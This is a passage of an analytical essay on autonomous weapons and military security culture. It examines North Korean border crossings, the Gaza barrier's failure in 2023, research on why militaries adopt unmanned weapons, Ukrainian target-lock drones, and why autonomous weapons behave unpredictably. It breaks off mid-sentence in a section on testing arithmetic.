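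On 1 January 2022 somebody crossed into North Korea, and the defence ministry thinks it was the gymnast returning home. Daum's *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* gives the Joint Chiefs' timeline. At 12:51 p.m. a camera recorded him near the Civilian Control Line, which marks off the restricted area south of the border, and the military sent a warning message but did nothing more. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence, and this time the alarm went off and the guards responded.

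According to Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea Due to Misjudgments*, six soldiers checked the fence for damage and reported "no abnormalities". (Yang puts the climb at 12:51, apparently confusing two events.) Cameras had recorded the man five times, but the video server's clock was about four minutes off, so staff replayed the wrong minutes of footage. The control room closed the matter without telling the battalion commander. When a thermal device found the man inside the zone at 9:17 p.m., officers assumed he was a northerner coming south, and by 10:49 he was in North Korea.

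Unlike the guards who ignored an alarm in 2021, the soldiers in 2022 took one seriously, but their expectations led them to the wrong conclusion. They looked for damage to the fence, though a man can climb over without leaving any, and the officers expected people to come from the north. Soldiers may be able to notice what their orders left out, as Suchman argues, but nobody did so that evening.

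None of the four crossings was an attack, so these lapses are weak grounds for making the guns automatic and removing the guards from the process. A gun that presumed every intruder to be an enemy might well have killed the swimmer, who could not have known the password, and it would have done nothing in November 2020, when the sensors detected nobody. If connected to the fence alarms, it would also have turned towards birds and gusts of wind several times an hour. Better recognition software could remove most of those false targets, but it could not have determined from a picture of a man in a diving suit why he had come.

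### Fewer guards and more software

In response to the 2021 crossing, the defence ministry dismissed the commander of the 22nd Division, which guarded that stretch of the border, and announced a trial of an AI monitoring system there, according to NK News' *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment*. Janes' *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems* reports that contractors finished installing new thermal cameras in December 2024, and that the procurement agency says they have reduced problems caused by false alarms.

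On 7 April 2026 South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that the number of soldiers guarding the front line would fall from about 22,000 to 6,000. *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops* (Yun, 2026) describes a shift from guard posts and barbed wire to a wider "area defense", in which AI-based surveillance would monitor the border and the other soldiers would move to bases in the rear and come forward in an emergency. Critics doubted that technology could make up for the reduction, particularly while North Korea was strengthening its positions along the line. Two days later Ahn wrote on Facebook that 6,000 was a target for about 2040, subject to reviews at each stage (ABC Color, *Seúl aclara que la reducción de tropas en frontera intercoreana será "gradual"*, 2026).

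Ahn's main argument is that South Korea is running short of soldiers. The country had about 560,000 active troops in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and the supply of eligible male conscripts could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045. Ahn called it "physically impossible" to keep posting soldiers all along the fence. Even someone who thought the sensors were mediocre could accept this argument, since the alternative may be an unstaffed post.

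Brigades from the front-line divisions currently take turns guarding the border. Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports that the army plans to form dedicated guard units in two divisions, including the 22nd, on 1 October 2027 and assess them before creating larger ones. According to UA.News, the surveillance upgrade is due to be finished in 2028, and an AI system is due to manage border operations in 2033.

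Inside the zone, the army is rebuilding a guard post that it demolished under an agreement with the North. Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes a tower that will be unmanned in peacetime. It will have radar, cameras and laser sensors, as well as machine guns and grenade launchers that soldiers fire by remote control. The work is due to finish in 2029.

None of this requires a gun that fires without approval. *Defense Innovation 4.0*, the Ministry of National Defense's modernisation plan, proposes to expand unmanned guarding of the border. It also sets out stages for combining soldiers with uncrewed systems, from a remote control centre, through an automation pilot, to "full automation", but the list does not specify whether full automation would include the decision to shoot.

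A shortage of computing power is also an obstacle for now. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that usually run AI software, but it has around 500 and lacks the space to house many more, according to Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. Remote guns can also fail mechanically. In May 2020, after North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post, a battalion commander ordered his troops to return fire, but the post's remotely fired machine gun malfunctioned, Asia Economy reported.

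The plan's success also depends on what happens after an alarm. In 2022 the sensors detected the climber at once, and six soldiers were close enough to check the fence. The army lost him because of a badly set clock, a mistaken assumption and a failure to report, none of which a better camera would fix. Software that tracked him continuously might have corrected the clock error. But under the new arrangement the soldiers who respond may have to travel from a base in the rear, so a mistaken report of "no abnormalities" would take longer to correct.

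### The Gaza barrier and its reference scenarios

Israel reduced its border force before South Korea did, and it faced an enemy that meant to attack. From 2007 it installed Sentry Tech, known in Hebrew as Roah-Yora ("sees-fires"), a row of heavy machine guns in armoured pillboxes a few hundred metres apart along the Gaza fence. The gun could find a target and track it automatically, but an operator in a control room had to fire it. Operators have shot dozens of people with the guns, although Israeli sources have said they used them mainly for warning shots. Israeli sources have also said that authorising a killing was complex but could take less than two minutes.

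New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* calls these weapons autonomous. Most other accounts describe them as remotely controlled, with an operator in the loop. Sentry Tech's performance on 7 October 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine can choose targets well.

The guns were part of a barrier that Israel completed in December 2021 for NIS 3.5 billion, roughly a billion dollars. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, published a month after the attack, reports that most of the money went on an underground wall to stop Hamas fighters from tunnelling into Israel, as they had in the 2014 war. Above ground, the designers used a type of fence that had been proven only against migrants on the Egyptian border. Yehoshua Kalisky of the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research centre, told Globes that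 the fence was designed around a scenario from the 2006 Lebanon war, when Hezbollah fighters used a ladder to get over a high fence. He said nobody had thought that attackers would fly over it or break through it with heavy machinery.

The underground wall may well have worked as intended, since the attackers in 2023 came over and through the fence. The planners' tunnel scenario was accurate when they adopted it, and closing the tunnels gave Hamas a reason to look for another way in.

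As confidence in the barrier grew, the army withdrew the soldiers guarding the border communities, reduced its units in the area and put cameras in their place. Avner Barnea, a former officer of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told Globes that people who believe a fence will stop every relevant threat come to think half a battalion on standby is enough. New Lines Magazine reports that policymakers also disarmed local security teams, and that the army moved three battalions from the Gaza border to the West Bank a few days before the attack.

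### How the defence lost its sight

The attackers began by disabling the cameras, the communications and the remotely fired guns, partly with drones that anyone can buy online. Three observation balloons that should have given the defenders a second view had stopped working weeks before, and the army had put off repairs until after the holidays. Soldiers in control rooms lost the pictures and links they needed to operate the guns, and commanders further back struggled to see how large the attack was. Fighters then crossed the fence with bulldozers, motorbikes, pickup trucks and paragliders. They killed an estimated 767 civilians and 376 members of the security forces, and took more than 200 hostages, according to New Lines Magazine.

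In February 2025 the Israeli military released a summary of its own investigations, which concluded that it had misread Hamas's intentions, underestimated its abilities and failed to protect Israeli civilians. An official who presented the findings said planners had assumed that Hamas could, at worst, mount a ground attack at up to eight points on the border. In fact Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

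This finding shows that the planners had considered a ground attack but underestimated its size. They made a similar error about rockets. Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence system had faced at most 470 rockets in a day, and on 7 October Hamas fired about 3,000 in 20 minutes, according to *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023). A reference scenario can describe the right kind of attack and still be useless if it is far too small, because a reserve that can close eight breaches cannot close 60, however accurately the sensors report them.

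An autonomous gun would not have needed a link to an operator and might have kept firing for longer, so someone who favours such weapons could argue that human control was the weak point. But the attackers also struck the guns themselves, which Barnea told Globes were visible to everyone, and an autonomous gun would still have needed working sensors. The simple rule that nobody should be in the area also stopped holding within minutes, as Israeli soldiers and residents were soon fighting or fleeing there, and nobody would have been able to tell the gun to stop.

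### Technology or command

Israelis and outside analysts disagree about what to blame. New Lines Magazine emphasises reliance on technology and a wider decay of the army. It argues that Israeli leaders treated the barrier as a substitute for a political settlement, used it to promote defence exports, and built in few backups. An Israeli colonel, Yehuda Vach, had warned in an internal military journal in 2019 that the fence created an illusion of safety. The Conversation similarly describes how sensors and machine learning were supposed to reduce the need for border guards without weakening security. It concludes that security agencies should check what secondary protection they have.

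Carchidi, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, objects to calling this a high-tech failure. Hamas went around the sensors, guns and interceptors or destroyed them. The equipment did not malfunction in the way that engineers fear from AI, when a system's performance collapses on data unlike its training data. He blames commanders who misunderstood what the equipment was for, left the border thinly staffed and provided no backup.

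Rimer goes further in *October 7 failure*, arguing that the high command was overconfident and held to "containment", the policy of keeping Hamas behind the barrier in the belief that it was deterred and preferred economic gains to war. He writes that Israeli intelligence had stopped intercepting Hamas's tactical radio traffic, and that senior officers disregarded a plain warning sign when dozens of Israeli SIM cards came on at once inside Gaza. Rimer is a former senior security official who now consults on AI and cyber security, so he has some interest in clearing the technology of blame, but his examples do concern decisions that people made.

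The military's investigations support this second reading on the question of warning. If officers believe that an enemy does not want to fight, they will explain away whatever the sensors pick up. Globes reports that suspicious movement in Gaza before the attack convinced the head of the Shin Bet to send a special team south, but he could not persuade the army's leaders to prepare. Those leaders would have explained away evidence from better cameras too. However, the military did not examine the government's policy, so its findings are a poor guide to how much the government's choice of containment was to blame.

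The two readings are harder to separate for the missing troops. Carchidi leaves open whether the army reduced its troops on the border because it trusted the equipment or because it considered the West Bank more urgent, and suggests that both may be true. Moving three battalions to the West Bank was a decision about priorities, but it seemed safe only because commanders thought the Gaza border could do without them, and the barrier was a large part of the reason.

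Brigadier General Eran Ortal, who ran an Israeli military research centre until shortly before the attack, had argued in 2018 that defences such as Iron Dome and the barrier helped Israeli governments pursue restraint towards Gaza, because ordinary life could continue, and that this restraint gave Hamas time to grow stronger. He also warned against expecting the new barrier to be less vulnerable than earlier ones. If Ortal is right, reliance on technology and containment are not rival explanations, because the technology made containment tolerable and containment gave people a reason to keep trusting the technology. His argument is plausible but hard to test, because governments have followed similar policies without such defences.

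Giora Eiland, a retired major general, told Globes that if commanders had put the chance of an attack at, say, 10 percent the night before, they should also have considered how bad it would be and how little effort it would take to prepare. They could have woken the troops at four in the morning and flown uncrewed aircraft for a few hours, without calling up reserves or convening the cabinet. At those odds, nine out of ten alerts would be false, and troops who are woken for nothing may start to treat alerts as the Korean guards treated their alarms. Still, one real attack in ten alerts is a much better rate than those guards had. Eiland's precaution would also have required enough soldiers stationed near the fence.

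## Whether security culture explains the adoption of autonomous weapons

The causal claim about security culture is that organisations that believe threats are controllable adopt autonomous weapons earlier, more widely or with fewer safeguards than other organisations facing the same threats. This claim covers Israel's decision to build the Gaza barrier and its guns, as well as the later decision to withdraw the soldiers behind it. Israeli commanders withdrew the soldiers as they came to trust the barrier, but that trust does not explain why Israel had built it.

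To tell whether belief affects adoption, a researcher has to compare armies that face the same threats. In an invented example, ten of 20 armies believe they can list the attacks they will face, and the other ten are sceptical. Eight of the confident armies and four of the sceptical ones have bought drones that choose their own targets, so confidence seems to double the rate of adoption. But enemies jam the radio links of all twelve armies that bought the drones and of none of the other eight, so belief made no difference to which armies bought them.

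Good evidence that security culture explains the adoption of autonomous weapons would come from comparing two organisations with the same enemy, similar budgets and access to the same technology. Documents written before the purchase would show that one trusted its list of threats while the other expected surprises. The first would then buy earlier, buy more, or drop a safeguard that the other kept. The claim would be weakened if organisations that expected surprises bought just as readily, if purchases followed changes in the enemy's weapons whatever the buyers believed, or if buyers came to trust their lists only after they had the weapons. No published study seems to make this comparison for autonomous weapons. Researchers have studied other beliefs, other weapons and single countries, and two armies in the war in Ukraine have adopted some of the relevant functions at the same time.

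### Other reasons to buy

Many states own automatic defensive weapons, and a shared worry about missiles that arrive too fast for people to handle is a more likely explanation than a shared security culture. But speed is a poor explanation for automatic guns on a border, where intruders come on foot.

At least in South Korea, a shortage of soldiers explains the border guns better than security culture does. But planners can also cut the number of soldiers because they expect machines to replace them. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on uncrewed warfare, accepts that sophisticated unmanned weapons are worth pursuing but urges more caution about using them to justify a smaller human force.

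The wish to avoid casualties is a reason to take the crew out of an aircraft, but a much weaker reason to let the aircraft select its own targets, because a pilot at a base on another continent is just as safe when she selects them herself.

Jamming gives militaries a reason to hand lethal decisions to the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in those decisions, considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a remotely controlled weapon is useless without its link. The group adds that without a link, nobody can call an autonomous weapon back either. But militaries do not always buy autonomous weapons when communications are poor. Remote control is very difficult under water, so an underwater drone has to act largely on its own. At a Hoover Institution event in March 2025, the political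 scientist Jacquelyn Schneider suggested that this had made the US Navy reluctant to invest in such drones. However, the navy was not fighting an underwater war, so it could wait.

Competition with rivals is harder to separate from culture. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes countries developing military AI under pressure to match one another. Even when a rival's weapons are real, the belief that falling behind is the worst danger is part of a security culture. Bächle and Bareis argue that a rhetoric of fierce international competition makes weapons research seem urgent and legitimate. They cite a promotional video in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes its purpose as being "the initiator, not the victim of strategic technological surprises". An agency founded on the fear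 of surprise is a poor example of the controllability assumption, so even where culture drives the race, it may not be the culture the claim describes.

Companies might also create demand for autonomous weapons. *Investing in Emerging Technologies* (Schneider 2023) finds very few cases in which the American defence industry successfully developed a new technology that the Pentagon had not asked for. One exception is the Predator drone, in which General Atomics invested largely without encouragement, and which succeeded only because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the Hoover event, Schneider said this pattern might be changing, because new defence technology companies could supply a vision of future war if the military lacks a clear one. An audience member doubted that industry would lead without requirements and money from the Pentagon.

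### Schneider and Macdonald on American weapons

The strongest research on beliefs is *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), in which Schneider and Julia Macdonald ask why the United States bought some unmanned weapons and passed over others. They cover mines, torpedoes, missiles, satellites and drones. They use process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step to identify its causes. In a review with the same title as the book, Rhodes praises their use of documents and of interviews with senior officials such as Bill Perry and Bob Work.

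Schneider and Macdonald rank service identity first among the causes. Service identity is each armed service's picture of itself and of how it should fight. A navy built around large warships resisted the torpedo, which threatened to shift the advantage to smaller vessels. In the 1970s the air force resisted cruise missiles because it feared losing funding for its new B-1 bomber. Rivalry between services could overcome this resistance. The rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán recalled that the air force called all missiles "pilotless aircraft" to keep the army from getting control of them.

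They also identify two beliefs that dominated the past 30 years. One is that technology advances in revolutionary leaps, so whoever adopts the right weapons first gains a decisive advantage. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, spread this idea by cultivating officers and scholars who later rose to influential posts. The other belief, which came out of Vietnam, is that the American public will not support a war in which many Americans die. Macdonald said at the Hoover event that the second belief proved more durable because officers had learned it from experience rather than from a teacher.

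Neither belief is the same as the controllability assumption. An officer can believe in technological revolutions and still expect the enemy to surprise her, and casualty aversion is a belief about voters. Many of the weapons in the book, such as the Predator, are remotely controlled, so buying them did not require trusting a machine to choose targets. The book therefore supports the general idea that beliefs shape arsenals, but not the claim that the controllability assumption is one of those beliefs.

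Schneider's experience shows how a military can go on teaching a belief after researchers have revised it. She joined the air force in 2005 and learned as a young officer that support for a war falls as casualties rise. Years later, as a graduate student, she learned that researchers had qualified this claim, finding that Americans object to casualties mainly when they expect to lose or do not believe in the cause. Officers could pass on a mistaken belief about controllable threats in the same way.

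Reviewers have questioned how much the beliefs explain. In Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Wes Hutto finds the causal process somewhat ambiguous, because the people who promoted a technology succeeded only when outside events suited it. Rhodes thinks that Schneider and Macdonald could have said more about operational demand. The Predator was not the most advanced system available, but it could watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could. Studies in Intelligence's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2026) objects that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator, so its authors never test their thesis on the most promising case.

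Hutto's objection is persuasive on timing. James Roche, the secretary of the air force in 2001, recalled strong resistance to arming the Predator until "two buildings fell over". The air force had the same identity in August 2001 as in October, so its identity cannot explain why the resistance ended when it did. That identity can help explain why there was resistance, and why the air force adopted these drones far more than the other services once the war started.

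### National militaries compared

A study of one country cannot show what a different culture would have done. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that new sensors, computers and precision weapons were transforming war. The Soviet Union developed a theory of such wars before it acquired the technology. The United States developed the weapons for about a decade without changing its ideas about war. Israel used them in battle before the other two but was the last to develop a concept that recognised their importance.

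Adamsky explains these differences by culture. But in two of the three countries, the weapons came before the ideas, which counts against the view that ideas generally lead to purchases. Israeli officers may still have held unspoken assumptions about the threats they faced long before anyone wrote a doctrine, and a history of theories could miss these.

Military Strategy Magazine also reports that strategic culture affected how different militaries received the revolution. It suggests that the idea appealed to Americans as a way to use force with little loss of life and at low cost, when threats seemed minor and defence budgets were falling. But a military with a different culture might have found the idea attractive in the same circumstances.

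In *Fighting in the Future Tense*, Sherman (2022) asks why the United States develops autonomous weapons despite growing moral and legal objections abroad. He examines the history of American weapons innovation since 1939 and how the defence community talks about autonomy. He argues that the norms of international institutions conflict with those of security cultures, and that what he calls a "strategic imaginary" builds international politics into the making of the weapons. This plausibly explains why American planners see autonomy as necessary. However, if most of them share this outlook, it cannot explain why one American organisation buys earlier than another, and a comparison with other countries would need the same analysis of their debates.

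Comparisons of military AI across countries are at an early stage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, Farrell and Payne expect culture to shape military AI within organisations, nations and the international system, but they report only early signs of differences between the United States, Russia and China. *The Very Long Game* covers defence AI in 25 countries and would be a good starting point for a matched comparison, although defence AI includes much more than weapons that choose targets.

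*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, reports a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, which might reflect a cultural difference, but the survey sampled the public, not the people who buy weapons.

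### Drones that finish the attack

In Ukraine the most widely reported function is "target lock". The operator flies the drone towards the target, finds it on the video feed and marks it. Guidance software then steers the drone to follow the marked object. If the video or the command link fails, the drone can continue to the target by itself.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that operators often lose the signal before impact. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays his interview with Business Insider, explains that Russia jams the links and that some drones break contact through their own movements. For example, the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, uses a Starlink terminal that can lose the satellite in a steep dive. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones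 que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* adds that a company called The Fourth Law sells a guidance module that fits several types of drone. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June 2026 that people still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch.

A drone with target lock is closer to a homing missile than to an autonomous weapon, because the operator chooses the specific target. Some other uses come closer to autonomy. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches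 for the target and identifies it on its own. Another says footage of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines almost always shows AI selecting and recognising targets.

This last statement is hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's view that every system on the battlefield has a human in the loop "to a significant extent". He may count a person who chooses the area or the type of target as being in the loop. Outsiders cannot tell from footage whether a person or the software picked the target, since a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same either way.

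Less is known about the Russian side. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone as able to find and attack targets alone, but an enemy's description is weak evidence. In October 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Russia's long-range Geran drones can now navigate by stored images of the terrain, which makes them harder to stop by jamming satellite navigation. But a drone that navigates to coordinates a person chose is not selecting its own target.

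### Testing jamming and manpower

Jamming explains target lock well because the incentive it creates is strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army sends out 100 drones, that 60 lose their link just before impact and miss, and that the other 40 hit. If target lock saves half of the 60, hits rise from 40 to 70. An army would want this whether or not it believed it could list its threats in advance. It would not even have to consider the software reliable, since hits rise this much even though the lock fails half the time it is needed.

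Jamming would also explain why the last part of the flight is automated. A drone flying low towards a defended target is likely to lose its link near the end, which is where the software takes over. Russia and Ukraine have both worked on drones that rely less on outside signals, as one would expect if the conditions of the war are the cause. But this similarity is weaker evidence against a cultural explanation than it looks, because both armies grew out of the Soviet army and may have inherited some of the same assumptions.

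The shortage of soldiers explains less of the autonomy in use now. UNIAN reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way for its smaller army to hold out against Russia, by reducing how many decisions each operator makes and perhaps letting one person direct many drones. But target lock saves few operators if people still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch. Its immediate benefit is fewer wasted flights. The shortage of soldiers better explains the more ambitious plans, but it cannot be the only reason for them, since Russia has the larger army and is also pursuing autonomy.

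The reasons people give for keeping the operator are also evidence against a confident culture as the cause of adoption. An expert told UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians, so he expects operators to remain in the medium term. Valle writes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. People who reason this way would use an autonomous function while expecting it to fail. The enemy will also try to deceive it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) already discusses dummy targets as an answer to AI guidance, and guerrillas on the Ho Chi Minh Trail used similar deception.

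Culture may still explain why other countries did not have such drones ready. Schneider and Macdonald argue that the American arsenal, dominated by expensive remotely controlled aircraft, is poorly suited to a war like Ukraine's. The United States had the money and the engineers to build cheap drones with terminal guidance, but service identity and two decades of fighting enemies with weak air defences pushed it towards aircraft like the Predator.

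### Confidence that follows the purchase

A military's confidence that it can control threats may result from owning autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that military operations come to depend on a system once it is in service, and that "doctrine adapts to available capabilities rather than the reverse". The group does not test this claim, but it is consistent with Adamsky's account of Israel, which used the new weapons before it had a concept for them. Schneider adds that research spending when budgets are large limits a military's choices when budgets are small, so an early purchase can shape later decisions even if nobody would make the same purchase again.

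The belief that a weapon is inevitable can have the same effect. Hutto repeats the book's story of a Marine who told colleagues that it did not matter whether they thought manned or unmanned systems were better, because "Unmanned is the future". If enough officers reason this way, they will stop comparing the two and make the prediction come true.

Confidence in the Gaza barrier also seems to have grown after the purchase. Quiet months probably strengthened it more than they should have, because officers who have just bought a barrier are likely to credit it for the quiet. A border can be just as quiet while the enemy prepares one large attack, so a quiet month is weak evidence that the barrier has deterred them.

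In South Korea, some of the confidence seems to have come before the purchase, because the defence minister promised a "scientific guard system" before the army had it. But he made the promise while apologising for a breach of the border, when any minister would want to sound confident. Belief and purchase may also strengthen each other, in which case knowing which came first would not fully explain adoption.

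When the South Korean army tries out its dedicated guard units in two divisions, researchers could survey officers there and in divisions still waiting for the units. They could ask what attacks the officers expect and how many soldiers they think they need, then repeat the questions a year later. If confidence rose only in the divisions that had received the new units and sensors, the equipment would be the likelier cause.

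### Timing, scale, safeguards and reliance

The evidence does not support the claim that security culture explains when militaries adopted autonomous weapons. The US Navy neglected its torpedoes after the First World War and resumed serious development during the Second, the Air Force armed the Predator after the attacks of 2001, and target lock spread under heavy jamming. War changed what each military needed faster than it could have changed the military's culture. The services' sense of identity sometimes delayed adoption, but the controllability assumption did not clearly speed it up in any case.

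Schneider and Macdonald give good reasons to think that culture affects how much a military spends on different kinds of weapons. Nobody has shown that the controllability assumption also affects spending. That assumption had a narrower effect in Gaza, where the planners' focus on tunnels shaped the barrier, but Israel might have built a barrier whatever the planners believed.

The evidence is thinnest on safeguards. Ukrainian experts who expect errors want to keep the human operator, as the claim would predict of sceptics, but there is no confident army in the same position for comparison. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Pentagon considers moving slowly more dangerous than moving before it has resolved questions of safety and oversight. Fear of losing a race is enough to explain that attitude, and a military can have that fear without believing it knows what attacks are coming.

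The evidence for a cultural explanation is strongest in how organisations use a weapon after acquiring it. American crews of the Aegis and Patriot air defences developed different habits of supervising automation, although they served the same country and faced similar technical problems. In Gaza, trust in the barrier made it seem safe to move soldiers elsewhere. The planned troop cuts on the Korean border are weaker evidence, because the shortage of conscripts alone could explain them.

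## What makes an autonomous weapon unpredictable

An army that moves soldiers elsewhere because it trusts a weapon is relying on a prediction about what the weapon will do. People who call autonomous weapons unpredictable can mean three things. The software may do something its designers did not expect. The weapon may end up in surroundings they did not foresee. Or the weapon may work as intended, but its user may still not know when, where or whom it will strike.

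An autonomous weapon can be unpredictable in three ways. Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition to destroy enemy radars in a valley. Its software may behave unpredictably, for example if a clock fault at midnight erases the limits of its search area and it flies on into the next valley. Its surroundings may include something unforeseen, such as a weather service's radar van, which it attacks because nobody had thought about civilian radars. Even if it does what the officer intended and destroys an enemy radar, she could not have said beforehand which radar it would hit, when, or that the radar would be beside a clinic.

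Engineers can repair the clock, and testers can add civilian radars to their trials, but even with both fixes, the officer would not have known at launch where the enemy's radar was going to be. To reduce that uncertainty, she would have to limit the munition to a smaller area or a shorter time, or look at the target herself before the munition attacked.

Even with a very simple weapon, the user may not know whom it will kill. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, give the landmine as an obvious example of weak human control. A mine works about as predictably as a weapon can, since it explodes when something presses on it. But the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it or in what year.

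### Predicting and understanding

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers both predictability and understandability. An AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can follow, but it can meet one of these conditions without the other. A crew that has watched a gun hit a thousand drones may predict its next shot well without knowing how the software recognises a drone. An engineer may understand every rule in a program but be unable to predict what it will do tomorrow, because she does not know what its sensors will pick up.

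Understanding how a system works is most useful in conditions where nobody has tested it. Software that has learned to recognise tanks partly by the churned mud around them would do well in trials on soft ground. Someone who knew only the test score would have no reason to expect it to do worse on a paved road, but someone who knew it relied on the mud could predict this.

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, concludes that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable. Both depend partly on the user and the surroundings. A munition may be fairly predictable to its designers over a desert and much less so to a new conscript over a town, so a manufacturer's claim that a weapon is "predictable" means little unless it specifies the user and the setting.

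### Where the surprises come from

Large programs contain many mistakes. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave at least 2,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody would know which ones. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but that took teams of engineers for only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the method is unworkable for much larger programs.

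Parts that work separately can also fail together, or fail in conditions that nobody tested. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all.

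Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that researchers have known since the 1950s of formal mathematical limits on predicting what artificial systems will do. These limits rule out a prediction method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove useful things about a particular program, especially if it is small.

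The behaviour of software that learns from examples also depends on those examples. Spazian and colleagues list the most common problems as incomplete data, poor data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. Such differences are very likely in war, because developers cannot collect data from a battle before it happens. A program that learned from intact vehicles in summer may have to recognise burnt ones in snow, or a model the enemy has only recently acquired.

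Recent work still treats the unpredictability of autonomous weapons as an open problem. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the causes of unpredictable and possibly harmful outcomes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. These warnings describe possible failures without measuring how often they occur, and outsiders still lack the data to measure that for weapons now in service.

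Engineers could partly make up for missing tests by examining how the software reaches its answers, but they often cannot do this with large neural networks. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque *in practice* if an expert could understand it but has no realistic chance to, because the system has too many connections or its makers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone finishes reviewing the last version. It is opaque *in principle* if nobody is in a position to understand it. For example, if a program can rewrite itself during a mission, people may be unable to tell afterwards which code was running. Wood and Rebera argue that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

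Scharre describes a 2015 experiment that tested neural networks on images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks, which were generally good at recognising objects, identified the images as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Image recognition has changed a lot since then, so the experiment is poor evidence of current error rates. Scharre was worried by the kind of mistake. An operator can guess that a machine might confuse a truck with a bus, and watch for that, but would be unlikely to guess that it might identify static as an animal.

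An enemy will deliberately look for mistakes that an autonomous weapon makes. The enemy can break into the weapon's software, send it false signals, or exploit its habits. Scharre calls exploiting habits "behavioral hacking", and it requires no access to the code. If a drone always turns away from a certain kind of radar signal, an enemy who notices this can drive it away with a transmitter that imitates the signal.

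The enemy can also change the surroundings. Bode and Watts observe that machines have become better at recognising military vehicles and radars, which gives the enemy a reason to hide this equipment among other objects. They expect this to draw loitering munitions into populated areas. A munition that works well in open country could therefore lead the enemy to move its equipment to places where the munition works badly.

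Interactions between weapons can also surprise their users. Spazian and colleagues warn of feedback loops among autonomous systems, particularly in swarms. Suppose each drone in a swarm raises its confidence in a target when its neighbours report the same one. One drone identifies a tractor as a missile launcher with low confidence and reports it. A second drone has only a blurred view, but the report raises its confidence enough that it sends its own, which then raises the first drone's confidence. The swarm ends up with high confidence in a target that each drone alone would have rated as doubtful, even though every drone followed its rule correctly.

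A military can test how its own drones interact with each other, but not how they interact with the enemy's. The US National Security Commission on AI, which *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* quotes, described the interactions between such systems on the battlefield as "challenging and untested". Extra safeguards do not always help. Spazian and colleagues note that backup components can make a system more complex or encourage its operator to supervise it less carefully.

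### The boundary of safe behaviour

An autonomous weapon can be unpredictable without behaving erratically. Scharre points out that a complex system may be predictable in most conditions even though nobody knows exactly where it will fail. The F-22's computers, for example, could work normally on one side of the International Date Line and shut down on the other. A pilot could have correctly called the aircraft predictable nearly everywhere she had flown it and still had no warning of that failure.

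Testing can narrow this uncertainty, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Let *p* be the probability that a weapon fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers then ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record becomes surprising, which by convention means a probability below 5 percent. So they set

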